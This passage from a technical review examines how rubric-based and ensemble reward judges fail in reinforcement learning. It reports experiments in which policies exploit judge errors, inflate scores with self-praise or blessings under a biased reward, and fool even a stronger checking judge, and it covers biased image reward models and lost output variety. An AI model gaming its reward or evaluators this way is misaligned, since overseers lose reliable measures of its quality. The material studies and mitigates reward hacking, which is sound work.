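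This estimate treats the policy's answers as fixed, but a policy trained on the mixed reward would write different ones. It would also learn whatever raises the overall judge's score. Once that score is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent check, so a developer who wants both an overall score in the reward and an independent check needs a separate judge for each.

There is little direct evidence about combining an overall verdict with attribute verdicts. In the UnifiedReward-Flex experiments, adding the overall verdict made little difference. An overall judge is also not necessarily better than one that scores attributes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used for training.

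### Exploiting the judge's errors

Padding can succeed even if every verdict is right, but a policy can also earn reward from wrong verdicts. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table compares GPT-OSS-120B with a weaker judge. Agreement is the share of verdicts that matched the panel's majority in a test before training.

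| Training judge | Subject | Agreement (%) | Wrong share of new credits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

These shares overstate how much the policy has learned to exploit the judge, because random errors also create new credits and account for a growing share of these credits when real improvement slows. The rewards are better evidence of exploitation. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward levelled off, and the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 before falling to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini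 in much the same way.

Of 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, 36 percent involved an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In another 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer did not say. In the rest, the answer was on topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models.

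This failure can also occur with a single score, because every automatic score has errors. Rubrics add more errors when they contain compound criteria, because a judge may check only part of each one. Giving each requirement its own criterion might prevent many of these errors, but it would also require more verdicts, each of which could be wrong in the answer's favour. Using a more accurate judge is the best-supported remedy here. Both subjects showed the same large difference between judges, although each setting had only one training run.

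### Biases that every attribute inherits

When one judge scores all the attributes, averaging the scores does not reduce a bias they share. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a reward to see how a policy would respond. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of instruction-following tasks. A judge scored each answer against its rubric, and the trainer added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

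Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. It began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in the instruction data. A bias tended to take hold sooner if the favoured feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. In five of the six cases, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent within the next 100 steps, so a developer who revised the criteria every few hundred steps could be too late.

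Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Two settings showed no reward hacking, but this may be only because the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it in the time available.

For images, even separate reward models can share a bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied several popular ones, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPS. They left the image models unchanged and used each reward model to optimise the random noise from which a picture starts. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. When prompts did not mention race, optimising for ImageReward or HPS turned more than 80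 percent of pictures of Black people into pictures of people whom a classifier labelled as White.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest. Each of these reward models gives a single overall score, so decomposition did not cause the bias, but it would not necessarily remove it either. PickScore, HPS and a widely used aesthetic score are all built on CLIP. A developer who used CLIP for fidelity to the prompt, the aesthetic score for beauty and PickScore for general appeal would have three named attributes that all depend on how CLIP encodes the picture.

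Fine-tuning could cause the same problems as optimising the noise, since both methods search for whatever the scorer rates highly. The size of the effects may differ.

### What several judges can fix

Using different judges should reduce errors that they do not share. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested this in training, again with judges that read the rubric and gave one rating. In some runs they averaged two judges' ratings. In others they also discarded outputs on which the judges disagreed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. To discard an output, the trainer replaced its reward with the average of the others in its group, which gave it an advantage of zero.

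The runs in the last two rows of the next table used each judge's expected rating instead of its written one. They weighted each rating by 1/(1 + variance), so a judge whose probabilities were more spread out counted for less. Suppose one judge has an expected rating of 4 with a variance of 0.25, and the other has 3 with a variance of 1. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.62, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

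| Judges used in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disagreements discarded | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements discarded | 0.364 |

Averaging alone did worse than using the better judge in the pair. Discarding outputs on which the judges disagreed helped both pairs, but the size of the gain is doubtful. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no outputs discarded, 0.273 with 2 percent discarded, 0.330 with 5 percent and 0.301 with 9 percent. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall, rise and fall again, so much of this variation may be chance. The researchers also chose the threshold for HealthBench using HealthBench prompts. On GPQA-Diamond,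 where they chose it on separate questions and trained five times, the difference between the best pair (0.412) and the best single judge (0.406) was not significant.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that discarding disagreements between judges has a drawback for safety. If one judge flags a dangerous recommendation and the other misses it, the output receives no penalty. Letting either judge veto an output would handle this case better.

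Reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several trained reward models, have the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and others, 2024), cited by Wang, Hao and colleagues, states in its subtitle that such ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. We would expect this if the models share some of their errors, since averaging cannot remove shared errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies can also share errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge meant to check them. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence of quality than agreement with people.

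### Loss of variety

Scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal that they have all become alike. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to make them so. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to draw two pictures, whose rewards are 0.80 and 0.82. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy draws the second picture 1.2 times as often as the first. The ratio rises to 7.4 with β = 0.01 and to almost 500 million with β = 0.001. Without a penalty, the best policy draws only the picture with the highest reward, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

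The penalty is also weaker in practice than in this formula, because GRPO calculates it from the current policy's outputs. Once the policy stops producing a certain kind of picture, none of the outputs used to calculate the penalty will show that it is missing.

Their remedy, called DRIFT, rewards each picture for differing from the others in its group. The trainer limits this bonus, so that a bizarre picture can't earn too much, and normalises it separately from the quality reward:

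A = A_quality + λ · A_diversity

This reward has two attributes, combined much as in GDPO, except that one attribute describes the group rather than a single picture. DRIFT also trains on pictures with similar rewards and adds noise to the prompts. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore. DRIFT calculated its bonus with DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity.

| Measure (higher is better) | Original | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
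|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Variety, DreamSim | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Variety, CLIP | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Variety, Vendi score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 44.9 |

DRIFT reached a much higher reward than GRPO with a KL penalty, without losing more variety. But its clear lead in variety is on DreamSim, the measure it was trained on. On the Vendi score the two are nearly equal, and both fall far short of the original model. The table doesn't show how much the diversity reward contributed, because DRIFT makes three changes at once. In a separate test, variety fell further when λ was very small, which suggests that the diversity reward helps preserve variety.

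The bonus can change which policy is best, although Liu, Li and colleagues claim to prove that it doesn't. Their argument relies on the bonuses cancelling out over the denoising stages, but by their own calculation the sum still depends on how much the final picture differs from its group. When there is no KL penalty, the bonus must change which policy is best in order to prevent collapse.

Each of these runs trained on one quality score, so loss of variety can also occur without a list of attributes. Adding more attributes that score each picture separately would not solve it, because portraits that all show the same face can each still score perfectly for anatomy, lighting and fidelity to the prompt.

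### When to stop

Many of these failures grow during training, so stopping early can limit them, but the training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's reward had peaked much earlier.

They propose a signal that requires no judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view. The developer then compares the probability that the policy gives each token of those answers with and without the rubric:

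Δ = average of [ ln p(token without rubric) − ln p(token with rubric) ]

If a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is −0.22. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, Δ approaches zero. In every main run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. But Δ measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, both Δ and the panel's rubric score improved almost to the end, while the answers became longer and less accurate.

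An agent that reads training logs can look for faults outside the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave such an agent the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from their six hacked runs, but no information about the added biases. It detected reward hacking in all six, usually close to the step where the hacking began. The test did not measure false alarms, and each run had only one artificial bias, which is easier to spot than several subtle ones.

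Human ratings on held-out prompts would be a more independent signal, though none of these experiments used them to decide when to stop. The raters should compare whole outputs without seeing the rubric, and they need enough time to check facts, since a long answer can look thorough at a glance. About 200 blind comparisons between the current policy and an earlier one would detect a 60–40 preference with 80 percent probability. Detecting a preference as strong as the panel's 78 percent for the original medical answers would take only about 25. Raters would have to see several outputs for the same prompt side by side to detect a loss of variety.
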